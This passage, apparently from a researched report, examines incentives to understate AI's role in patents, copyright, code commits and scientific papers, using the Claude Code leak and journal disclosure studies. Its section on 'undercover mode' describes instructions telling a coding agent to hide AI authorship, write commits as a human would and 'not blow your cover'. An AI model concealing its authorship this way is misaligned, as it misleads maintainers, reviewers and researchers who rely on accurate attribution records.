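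To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office thinks revising a prompt many times does not help the user's claim, because it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. It doesn't count choosing the best output as authorship either.

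The Office drew on disputes between people who commissioned work and the people who carried it out. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a software case, the appeals court held that someone who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk it is stored on. In *Andrien* (1991), by contrast, a man who had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps was the author, because his detailed directions left the printer with only mechanical work. The Office accepts that AI systems might one day follow instructions so closely that their contribution becomes mechanical too.

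Patent law credits the person who conceived an invention, whoever built it, while copyright law credits the person who wrote the words or code. An engineer who works out every step of an algorithm and has a model write the program could therefore own a valid patent on the algorithm but no copyright in the program.

People can still hold copyright in work that includes a model's output. If an engineer gives a model her own code and it remains recognisable in the result, she keeps the copyright in that part. She can also claim copyright in her original changes to the model's code and in her creative selection and arrangement of its output. The best-known example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with images from the AI image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office accepted Kashtanova's copyright in the text and in the arrangement of text and images, but not in the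 images.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use and modify, applies this reasoning to code in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). It compares the comic's images to a program's functions and modules. A developer who designs the program's structure and assembles those parts can own the whole, even if a model wrote some of them. FSFE therefore advises developers not to have a model produce a complete program.

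Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, describes a more typical session. A developer types "build a rate limiting module for the API". A coding agent plans the work, writes five files and revises them, and the developer runs the tests and accepts the result. Evren thinks developers probably hold copyright in modules they substantially redirected but probably not in code they accepted verbatim, and that the cases in between are unclear.

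For copyright, premise 2 (that a true account would endanger the benefit) has strong support where engineers accept a model's code unchanged. But an honest copyright applicant loses less than a patent applicant can. The copyright applicant gives up protection for the model's portions and keeps it for whatever people contributed, whereas a patent claim that no human conceived fails entirely.

### The duty to declare AI-generated material

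US patent applicants do not routinely have to declare their use of AI, but copyright applicants do. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires them to disclose AI-generated content in a work, briefly explain what the human author contributed, and exclude from their claim any AI-generated portion that is more than trivial. Applicants who are unsure how to do this can state that the work contains AI material, and the Office will follow up.

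The owner of an American work must apply to register it before suing for infringement in a US court, so a lab that wants to sue over its code must first declare the parts a model wrote.

The consequences of leaving AI-generated material out of a copyright application are fairly mild. The Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022 and cut back the registration when it discovered that Midjourney had made the images. The applicant, Kashtanova, lost only the protection that an honest application would not have secured. Applicants can also correct an omission by filing a supplementary registration, whereas a patent on an AI's invention may be impossible to correct.

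A court can disregard a copyright registration if the applicant knowingly gave the Copyright Office inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. A lab whose program had some human authorship could still argue that the Office would have accepted an honest application that excluded the model's code.

Omissions are also hard to detect. The FSFE considers it next to impossible to determine accurately whether a model wrote a given line, so projects depend on their contributors to tell them. A court could learn more by ordering a lab to hand over its agents' transcripts, but most disputes over code never get that far. Premise 3 (that nobody is likely to catch or punish an understatement) therefore holds fairly well for copyright, despite the duty to disclose.

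### The leak and the takedowns

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a debugging file that should not have been included. Anyone could use the file to recover the agent's original source code, about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X, and others soon posted copies on the code-hosting site GitHub.

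The leak exposed the "harness", the software that gives a model its instructions and lets it use other programs, but not Anthropic's AI models. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the harness is still commercially valuable because a competitor could use it to improve its own coding agent. Anthropic told Nolan that the cause was "human error, not a security breach".

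Trade secret law could do little to get the code back once it was public, so Anthropic turned to copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can demand that a website remove infringing copies, and a site that acts quickly avoids liability. After Anthropic's demand, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, the online folders in which developers keep their projects. Many were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the company narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 copies of it. A single notice can cover many repositories, though some reports give 8,100 as the number of notices.

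Anthropic narrowed its takedown request because the original was too broad, and the change does not suggest that the company doubted its copyright. Anthropic could demand the removal of the leaked code without explaining Claude's part in writing it. The sender of a takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and confirm, under penalty of perjury, that it may act for the copyright owner. The sender does not need to have registered the copyright, so the duty to declare AI-generated material when registering never applied.

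The code spread in another form despite takedowns. Within hours of the leak, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to rewrite the program in Python. Jin's version, Claw-Code, gained 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in about a day and was still online a month later.

### Whether Anthropic's copyright would hold

Anthropic's staff had already said publicly that Claude was writing Claude Code. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, had posted on X that Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. He had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months, and in two days he had submitted 49 sets of changes written entirely by Claude. Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, had said that Anthropic's products were "being entirely written by Claude".

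After the leak, law professor Edward Lee collected these statements in *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs*, a post on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World. "Vibe coding" means having a model write a program from instructions in ordinary language. Lee warned that a program written entirely this way might have no copyright under the Office's approach, and called it "a really bad idea" for any company to boast about one.

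Cherny's remark about small edits is particularly awkward for Anthropic because editing a model's output is one way a person can gain copyright in it. Someone sued for copying the code could quote him and ask the company to identify what its engineers wrote or changed.

But the statements do not establish who wrote the leaked code. Cherny was describing recent months, and Lee accepts that the statements leave unclear whether Claude wrote all 512,000 lines. Jenkins cites reports of a lower figure, around 90%. Even if Claude did write 90% of the code, Anthropic would not necessarily lose 90% of the copyright. The law firm Dykema argues in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026) that Anthropic's engineers could still own their choices about how to structure, organise and integrate Claude's output. A product with about 1,900 files involves many such choices, though the engineers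 could claim only those they made themselves.

Copyright in those choices would be narrow, but it could be enough against someone who posts the entire program, since a complete copy reproduces the engineers' arrangement along with Claude's code. It would be less useful against Claw-Code, because Anthropic would have to show that Jin's version copied its engineers' creative choices and not just the program's ideas and functions, which anyone may reuse. Dykema thinks the company could have a case if the rewrite kept the original's architecture.

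Courts could also reject the Copyright Office's position on prompts, as Lee does. His essay *Vibe Coding Authorship* argues that under existing precedents, people can be authors if they make an original selection and arrangement of elements through vibe coding. That would protect many developers who never write or edit the code themselves, though probably not someone who types one line and accepts the result.

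Guadamuz (2026) adds a practical argument in *AI has no copyright?* Software licences, company valuations and mergers all rest on copyright, so if code written by AI has none, a large and growing part of a very profitable industry's output is in the public domain. He thinks the law may have to change, but also suggests that existing law might already accommodate such code. A judge might well hesitate to make so much software free to copy, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling limits how far a court could stretch the idea of a human author.

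No court had applied the human-authorship requirement to code from an AI coding tool when Evren reviewed the law in spring 2026. The closest pending case was *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in which the artist Jason Allen is seeking copyright in an image he made with more than 600 prompts and then edited in Photoshop. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for OpenAI and Microsoft in a source code suit. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* describes a dispute about the companies taking programmers' code from GitHub, so the ruling does not bear on who owns what a model writes.

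The risk also depends on the country. In the United Kingdom, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. FSFE notes that British courts have not tested this rule on the output of language models. If the rule applies, a lab could say that a model wrote an entire program and still own the copyright, so it would have no reason to hide this.

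### Anthropic's later statements about AI-written code

Anthropic kept publicising how much of its code Claude writes after the leak, which suggests that copyright did not give it a strong reason to play down Claude's role. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* described OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that promote how much of their software AI makes. According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, Anthropic published an essay on 4 June stating that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code. That is lower than Cherny's figure, but it doesn't mean Anthropic had scaled back its claims, because he was describing one team and the essay described the whole company.

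This counts against premise 4 (that the benefit is worth more than advertising automation), at least for aggregate reports. In an invented example, the copyright in a product is worth $50 million if its source code leaks and nothing otherwise, and the chance of a leak is 2%, so the copyright's expected value is $1 million. If boasting about automation raises the chance of losing the copyright by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is $0.2 million, and a lab that gains $1 million of publicity from it might choose to keep boasting. After a leak, the same boast would have an expected cost of $10 million, and the lab would do better to keep quiet.

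Anthropic was in a different position again in June because it could not take back what Cherny and Krieger had said. Further statements would do little more damage to its copyright in old code. They could weaken its claim to new code, but a company-wide figure does not identify which programs Claude wrote. The June essay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic values publicity about automation, but weaker evidence about what it would disclose in a registration or a lawsuit. The people who write such essays may also not consult copyright lawyers first.

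Other companies have responded to the uncertainty in ways that don't necessarily hide anything. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. A company that keeps people involved for this reason has automated less of the work, so its records are accurate when they show human contributions.

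### Undercover mode

People who studied the leaked code found a feature called undercover mode. Claude Code normally lists Claude as a co-author in each commit and labels each pull request (a proposal to change a project) as generated by Claude Code. Undercover mode removes both. A programmer's blog post, *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, adds that the mode exists only in the version that Anthropic's employees use. It is on by default and switches off only in private repositories on a fixed list. Employees can force it on but not off.

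The mode also gives the model instructions, which include the sentence "Do not blow your cover." They forbid the model to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or internal projects, or to use any phrase that hints at AI authorship.

*Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes a rival coding tool, records two interpretations of undercover mode from the online discussion. Critics pointed to an instruction to write commit messages as a human developer would, and accused Anthropic of passing off AI work as human. Other commenters thought the feature was mostly meant to keep the company's codenames out of public records. Anthropic's statement to Nolan covered the cause of the leak and the safety of customer data, but not undercover mode.

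The codename explanation accounts for much of the design. Nobody can reliably remove a name from a public project's history once others have copied it, which would explain why employees cannot turn the mode off. But Anthropic could have protected its codenames without hiding the AI's help by keeping the normal co-author line, which already gives a public model's name when the software doesn't recognise the model in use. Whatever the intention, a commit that Claude wrote but that names only an employee understates the AI's role by omission in an item-level record.

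Copyright is an unlikely motive for undercover mode. The mode leaves Claude's co-author lines in Anthropic's private repositories, where the company keeps its proprietary code. If Anthropic had wanted to hide Claude's role to protect that code, it would have removed those lines, because a defendant who obtained the records in a lawsuit could find Claude's name on many commits.

Copyright could more plausibly encourage concealment through the rules of open-source projects. Many of these projects use copyright to set conditions on their code, such as requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. If a model's code has no copyright, nobody can attach conditions to it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports open-source projects, reports that some projects refuse all AI-generated contributions, partly to avoid such problems. FSFE warns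 that the legal complications may lead developers to conceal their use of AI.

A ban of this kind is a human-attribution rule, since the project accepts only contributions written by a person. If an Anthropic employee submitted a fix to such a project and credited Claude as co-author, the maintainers would almost certainly reject it. Without the credit, they would probably never know Claude was involved. The incentive condition therefore favours silence, even though the benefit of getting a fix accepted is small. But neither Kilo nor the programmer's blog identifies a project with a ban that received a commit made in undercover mode, so they provide no evidence that employees used the mode to get around one.

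The Software Freedom Conservancy asks contributors to keep a machine-readable record in the commit log of which AI system they used, its version and how it helped. Researchers could use such records to estimate how much public code AI writes. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default for ordinary users, but Anthropic's employees leave no record of AI use in public repositories when undercover mode is on. A count based on co-author lines would therefore miss these employees' AI-assisted contributions, even though Anthropic is one of the labs that outsiders most want to measure.

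## Scientific papers: bans on AI authors and how much AI use is declared

Scientific papers are better than patents or code commits for measuring how much people understate their use of AI, because most leading journals require authors to declare it. Researchers can compare those declarations with traces of AI in the papers.

### The rule for authors

Journals settled on a common rule soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) told journals that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. AI tools are not legal entities, so they also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage licence agreements. COPE required authors who use AI to disclose which tool they used and how.

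The ICMJE gives the same reason in *Use of AI by Authors* and warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments and AI help with data collection or analysis in the methods section. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, asks for a separate statement of the tool used, its purpose and how much the authors oversaw it. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* exempt basic checks of grammar and spelling.

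The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computer science conferences, has narrowed its disclosure rule. ACM (2023) told authors to disclose any content created with generative AI. By June 2026, when the blog post *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) welcomed the change, ACM had stopped requiring authors to disclose help with writing. They must still describe any use of AI in the research itself, including experimental design, coding and data analysis. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from ACM's computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new text. ACM authors who don't mention AI polishing of their prose are therefore not underreporting, and the disclosures still required cover the kind of work that matters for AI R&D automation.

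### Why the ban alone rarely rewards understatement

An author who admits that an AI did much of the work usually keeps the byline, whereas a patent applicant who admits that an AI conceived the invention may lose the patent. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) declares that he used Claude to write and check his analysis software and to draft parts of the paper, and he is still its only author. For a paper like his, r in the incentive condition (the added risk of losing the benefit by being candid) is close to zero.

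The risk of concealment rises when people contribute very little. The ICMJE requires every author to contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. Every author must also draft the paper or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. General supervision of a research group is not enough. If AI agents chose the question, ran the experiments, interpreted the results and wrote the paper, the person who started them might not have contributed enough to qualify, and the agents cannot be listed because they cannot be held accountable. Reporting this honestly could leave the paper without an eligible author, which would give that person a reason to exaggerate their own part.

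Few papers are likely to be in that position, because the ICMJE's first criterion is easier to meet than the patent test of conception. The engineer whose agents found a way to make training 10% cheaper probably could not honestly claim to be its inventor. But he reran their main experiment, so he helped acquire and interpret the data. If he also reviewed the paper critically, he would have a fair claim to be its author. The ICMJE lets the authors decide who qualifies, so a journal is unlikely to challenge him.

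Journals also have trouble catching authors who don't disclose their AI use. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not disclose it even when asked. One medical education journal does not ask, because its staff cannot screen for AI consistently. Elsevier tells authors to keep records of their AI use, such as prompts and outputs, and to provide them if an editor asks, but an editor who suspects nothing has little reason to ask. Premise 3 (that nobody is likely to catch or punish an understatement) therefore holds for most papers, but under the ordinary rules authors have little to gain from understating their AI use.

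### Where candour costs the paper or the grant

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reviewed the policies of 5,114 journals and found 27 that refuse AI-generated work altogether. One was the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in its field, which "does not consider papers generated using AI products". A mathematician who generated a paper with AI could not disclose this and still publish the paper there.

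The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a narrower ban in 2026 for position papers, which argue for a view. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves, use AI to edit the text only for copy-editing or similar changes, and state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions outright. For another 123, they requested proof of substantial human work, such as a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI's edits.

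The organisers rejected papers scoring at least 90% without appeal, and papers scoring at least 80% if the authors' other submissions also looked suspect. They lowered the threshold to 50% for authors who had declared no AI use or made no declaration, and rejected 22 papers on that basis. An author whose paper scored 60% was therefore safer if he had declared some copy-editing. Admitting that AI had drafted the paper would have meant admitting to breaking the rule. The policy thus gave authors whose papers AI had drafted a reason to declare only copy-editing, but no reason to hide AI's part in the research, which the rule allowed.

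Disclosing AI use can hurt applicants much more under NIH's 2025 policy, which bars grant applications that AI substantially developed, even if the applicant discloses it. The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, because some had submitted large numbers that AI tools may have generated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant is worth $1 million to a research group and its application has a 20% chance of success. Admitting that AI developed the application would reduce that chance to zero, so r is 0.2 and the expected cost of admitting it is $200,000. If understating AI's role has a 5% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the group $2 million, the expected cost of understating it is $100,000. The admission brings no useful publicity, so the group gains by understating AI's role unless the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. The group could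 also write the application itself, which is what NIH wants.

NIH has not said exactly how much AI help counts as substantial, so applicants who used a lot of it may honestly believe they complied. The policy also has little bearing on AI labs, which rarely depend on NIH grants. It applies to how people prepare applications, so a researcher can still propose a project in which AI does much of the work.

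### How often authors declare AI use

In the largest comparison of AI use with journal policy, He and Bu estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. Language models use certain adjectives more often than people do, so the mix of adjectives in a large group of abstracts indicates how much of the text came from a model. The method cannot determine whether a particular abstract contains AI-generated text.

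About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu found that AI text became more common after 2022 in journals with and without policies, with no significant difference in the rate of growth. This is weaker evidence against the policies than their title suggests, because most of them allow authors to use more AI as long as they declare it.

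The number of declarations is a better test. Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that declared AI help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that even in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI text for each one that declared it.

That ratio is rough because only 4,513 of the full texts dated from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% implies no more than about 20 declarations. The ratio also does not measure how many authors broke a rule, because some journals had no disclosure policy and some authors may have used AI only for corrections that their journal exempted.

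He and Bu's figures also give little sign that policies made authors more candid. Journals with an AI policy published two-thirds of the papers with declarations, but they also made up close to two-thirds of the journals studied. If the policies had a strong effect, these journals' share of the declarations should have been higher. The comparison is loose because journals publish different numbers of papers, and many policies may have been too recent to affect papers already in review.

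Cokyasar found a higher disclosure rate in engineering. He collected 1.84 million articles published from 2015 to 2025 in 256 journals and tracked 31 words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore". From March 2023 these words appeared in abstracts 82% more often than expected from their earlier trend. Four other formal words that models do not use especially often became 16% less common than expected, so a general move towards formal prose probably does not explain the increase.

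Cokyasar then measured declarations of AI use in a sample of 12,866 full texts. The sample contained none from before 2023 and only one from 2023, but the rate reached 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Cokyasar attributes the gap between these figures and those of He and Bu to how each study obtained its papers. The download links that He and Bu used led mostly to open-access copies, while Cokyasar's sample included subscription journals, many of them Elsevier's.

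Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with declarations in 2025. About 7% of its sampled articles had one, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar thinks the difference largely reflects where publishers ask authors to declare, since Elsevier gives them a separate section and standard wording. Elsevier also bans AI authors, so the ban alone does not stop people from declaring AI use. At other publishers, many authors may have declared nothing because they were never clearly asked.

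Even at Elsevier, the rate of declared AI use is far below what researchers report in surveys. Cokyasar cites an August 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84% of researchers said they used AI in their work. That figure includes uses that a declaration about writing would not cover, such as searching the literature, but the gap is large enough that a great deal of AI help could still be undeclared.

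### What computer scientists declare

Computer scientists declare AI use much more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading language-processing conference. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in its own section, while EMNLP let them put it in either the paper or a submission checklist.

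These rates are hard to compare directly with those for journals because computer scientists use AI tools more readily than most researchers, and the ICLR papers are more recent than those He and Bu studied. But a disclosure rate of 64% shows that many scientists will disclose AI use, and it supports Cokyasar's view that a visible place to declare it increases disclosure.

Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper's language, 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. The EMNLP statements followed a similar pattern.

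Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for different tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was about 3.5 for proposing hypotheses and 3.0 for writing code. It was lowest, at less than 2.5, for making a paper more readable, which is the use authors declare most often. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the task with little supervision.

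This pattern could arise if authors mostly used AI to polish their prose and declared it honestly, or if they declared the harmless uses and left out the rest. Mohapatra and Pruthi cannot tell which happened, because they had no record of AI use beyond what authors declared.

Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. One identical statement, which Pangram classified as AI-generated, appeared in 95 submissions, and shared authorship could not explain the repetition. It said that a language model had no part in the ideas, methodology or experimental design.

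The denial may be true of most of the 95 papers. But if authors asked a chatbot for a standard disclosure and pasted in the result, the chatbot had no way of knowing what other AI tools they had used. Readers therefore learn very little from the denial about any particular paper. The wording does show that authors care more about credit for the ideas than for the prose, since they acknowledge AI help only with the prose. A human-attribution rule could encourage such wording, but so could the fear that readers will trust AI-assisted work less. Experiments have directly tested whether readers do.

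### What the counts cannot measure

All three studies measure AI's role in writing better than its role in research. Suppose one team has AI agents design and run every experiment but writes the paper by hand, while another does all its own research and has a chatbot improve its English. A word count would flag only the second team, although the first has automated far more. He and Bu deliberately excluded statements about AI in experiments, and Cokyasar counted only statements about the text. Mohapatra and Pruthi did record research tasks, but they could not detect any that authors had left out.

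Even a complete declaration may leave AI's role unclear. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, gives the example of an author who declares using a model to suggest citations. The author may have checked each suggestion and searched for others, or may have let the model's suggestions determine which earlier work mattered. Mirończuk calls the latter "cognitive delegation" because the model's output shapes the substance of the paper. He argues that authors who delegate this way can still be responsible, as long as they can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims.

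His test is useful for deciding who should answer for a paper, but it would not reveal how much of the research was automated, because a scientist can study a result that an AI found until she can defend every step.

The studies also provide little evidence about AI labs. Labs submit papers to conferences such as ICLR, but Mohapatra and Pruthi did not report the labs' disclosure rates separately, and the journal studies cover mostly academic work. Labs can also publish on their own websites, where no journal's rules apply.

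The studies also do not isolate the effect of banning AI authors, because they have no comparison group of otherwise similar papers from places without the ban. He and Bu compared two groups of journals, but they treated bans on AI authors as background when they classified policies, so a journal that banned AI authors but had no disclosure rule could end up in the group without a policy. Their comparison tests rules about using and declaring AI, and the ban may apply equally to both groups.

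### AI first authors and papers from AI companies

The clearest exception to the ban is Agents4Science, a conference organised at Stanford in 2025 that required authors to list an AI as first author. This removed the usual reason to understate AI's role but may have created a reason to overstate it, because people who had done most of the work themselves needed to credit an AI to take part. Participants were also volunteers interested in AI-led research, so comparing their papers with ordinary ones would not show how much the usual ban distorts bylines. The conference does show that some researchers will list an AI as first author when the rules allow it.

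In early 2025, three start-ups that build AI systems for research, Sakana AI, Intology and Autoscience, submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review at ICLR workshops. TechCrunch reported at the time that Sakana told the conference's leaders beforehand and obtained the reviewers' consent, while Intology and Autoscience did neither.

The workshop reviewers who assessed Sakana's papers knew that a few submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of Sakana's three papers scored well enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it before publication. Intology and Autoscience announced their AI systems' role after the workshops had accepted their papers. Some academics complained that the companies were using unpaid reviewers to test and promote their products.

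The companies had more to gain from disclosing AI authorship after acceptance than at submission. Disclosure at submission could have prejudiced reviewers and would have brought little publicity. After acceptance, that risk had mostly passed, and the companies could advertise that their AI had written a paper good enough to pass peer review. They also had a scientific reason not to tell reviewers that a paper was AI-generated, since knowing this may change how people judge it. Sakana withheld this from reviewers without hiding anything from the organisers, which suggests that the other two companies could have done the same.

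These companies had far more to gain from announcing the automation than from passing the work off as human. Their silence was temporary because they wanted to sell the AI's authorship. An AI lab that publishes a new training method has less to gain from crediting its agents, since most readers will care more about whether the method works.

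## The reputational cost of admitting AI use

An engineer who leaves AI out of his account of an invention may be protecting a patent, or he may fear that colleagues will think less of him. The record looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If Congress allowed patents on inventions that no human conceived, engineers could disclose AI use without risking the patent, but those worried about their colleagues' opinion would have as much reason to hide it as before.

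In the incentive condition, a human-attribution rule raises r, the added risk of being candid, while the disclosure penalty lowers A, the value of announcing automation. Ordinary office work is a good place to study the penalty separately, because office workers don't have to prove that a human created their spreadsheets.

Ordinary office work is a good place to study the reputational penalty for admitting AI use separately from the effects of attribution rules, because nobody has to prove that a human made a spreadsheet.

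### Trust, competence and pay

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it.

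The penalty also appeared when disclosure was mandatory, so a journal that requires a declaration does not protect authors who comply. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Staying silent is therefore risky, though often the better choice. If admitting AI use lowers a client's trust by 20% and exposure lowers it by 30% (an invented figure), staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds.

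In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine reading a letter in which a managing director dismissed their coworker. Some learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations, and a replication confirmed the pattern. Schilke and Reimann think people see AI use as atypical and infer that the user is less committed and less authentic. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine.

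People also expect a dismissal letter to have a personal touch. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which using AI for technical tasks, such as writing code, drew far less criticism than using it for social ones.

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied how people judge the competence and effort of AI users. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In one, 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. The participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups, so needing help does not fully explain the penalty.

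The penalty depended on the task and on who was judging. In a hiring experiment, managers who did not use AI favoured candidates who did not use it either, while managers who often used it tended to prefer daily users. In another experiment, the penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI. Both results suggest the penalty should be smaller inside an AI lab than in most workplaces.

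The penalty may persist in AI labs, however. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. Of these experiments, this one most resembles an AI lab, because professionals were judging technical work in their own field. But engineers at a company that builds coding agents probably use AI more than most of the participants did in 2025.

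People also pay AI users less. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In the first, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average when nobody mentioned AI, but $33 when the designer had asked to use it. The gap, 1.23 standard deviations, is very large for an experiment of this kind. Two of the studies found the same effect with real workers and real money.

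Reif suggested to Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for employees whom evaluators already know. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by having participants imagine a designer they had worked with for four years. The designer's pay still fell from $53 to $40. But the participants only imagined knowing the designer, so Reif could still be right.

Kim and colleagues found that people cut AI users' pay because they thought those users deserved less credit. That belief could persist after the unfamiliarity that Schilke and Reimann emphasise fades. A manager who thinks AI use is normal may still conclude, perhaps rightly, that an engineer whose agents did the work has earned a smaller bonus.

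Later evidence is mixed on whether the penalty is fading. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did. Younger participants penalised AI use more, which counts against the theory that the penalty will fade as people who grew up with AI replace those who did not. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on how much detail news readers receive about AI use, found that disclosure does not always create a conflict between transparency and trust.

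### Scientific readers

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related subjects, most of whom had or were pursuing doctorates. The researchers chose 150 papers from before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, one edited by a language model, and one that the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Each reader rated one abstract of each type. About half knew which type they were reading, and the others had to guess.

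The guessers did no better than chance. They identified three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Trust, readers guessing | Trust, readers informed | Clarity, readers informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| Fully AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

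Informed readers rated the AI-edited abstracts highest for both trust and clarity, although the differences in clarity were not statistically significant. When they saw all three versions of the same abstract, 55% preferred the edited one. Fully AI-written abstracts came last for trust but not for clarity.

In the averages reported by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosure mainly increased trust for authors who had used AI for editing or not at all. Trust in fully AI-written abstracts hardly changed, although the researchers conclude that disclosure itself increases trust even in these.

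These results seem to contradict Schilke and Reimann's because the two teams compared disclosure with different things. Schilke and Reimann's control group in the dismissal experiment heard nothing about AI. Akpinar and colleagues asked their uninformed readers to guess whether AI was involved, and the readers' comments show that they looked for signs of it. Telling readers the answer let them concentrate on the abstract's quality. An author may therefore gain by declaring that AI only edited the text if readers already suspect its use, but may lose by raising the subject if they don't.

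Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 members of the public judged scientists who delegated part of their research to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable and expected it to produce less accurate results. They did not know whether the scientist had checked the output, and experts might have reacted differently.

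### Reviewers

Reviewers' reactions matter more than the public's to a researcher deciding what to declare in a paper. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) knew of no study that had tested whether declaring AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating.

The closest evidence comes from real conference reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used a statistical detector to find AI-generated text in papers at conferences averaging about 25,000 reviews each. According to Leysen and colleagues, the study found that human reviewers rated weak papers lower when the papers contained such text, but strong papers containing it were not rated lower. The study measured text that looked AI-generated, not what authors had declared, so the reviewers may have been reacting to poor writing.

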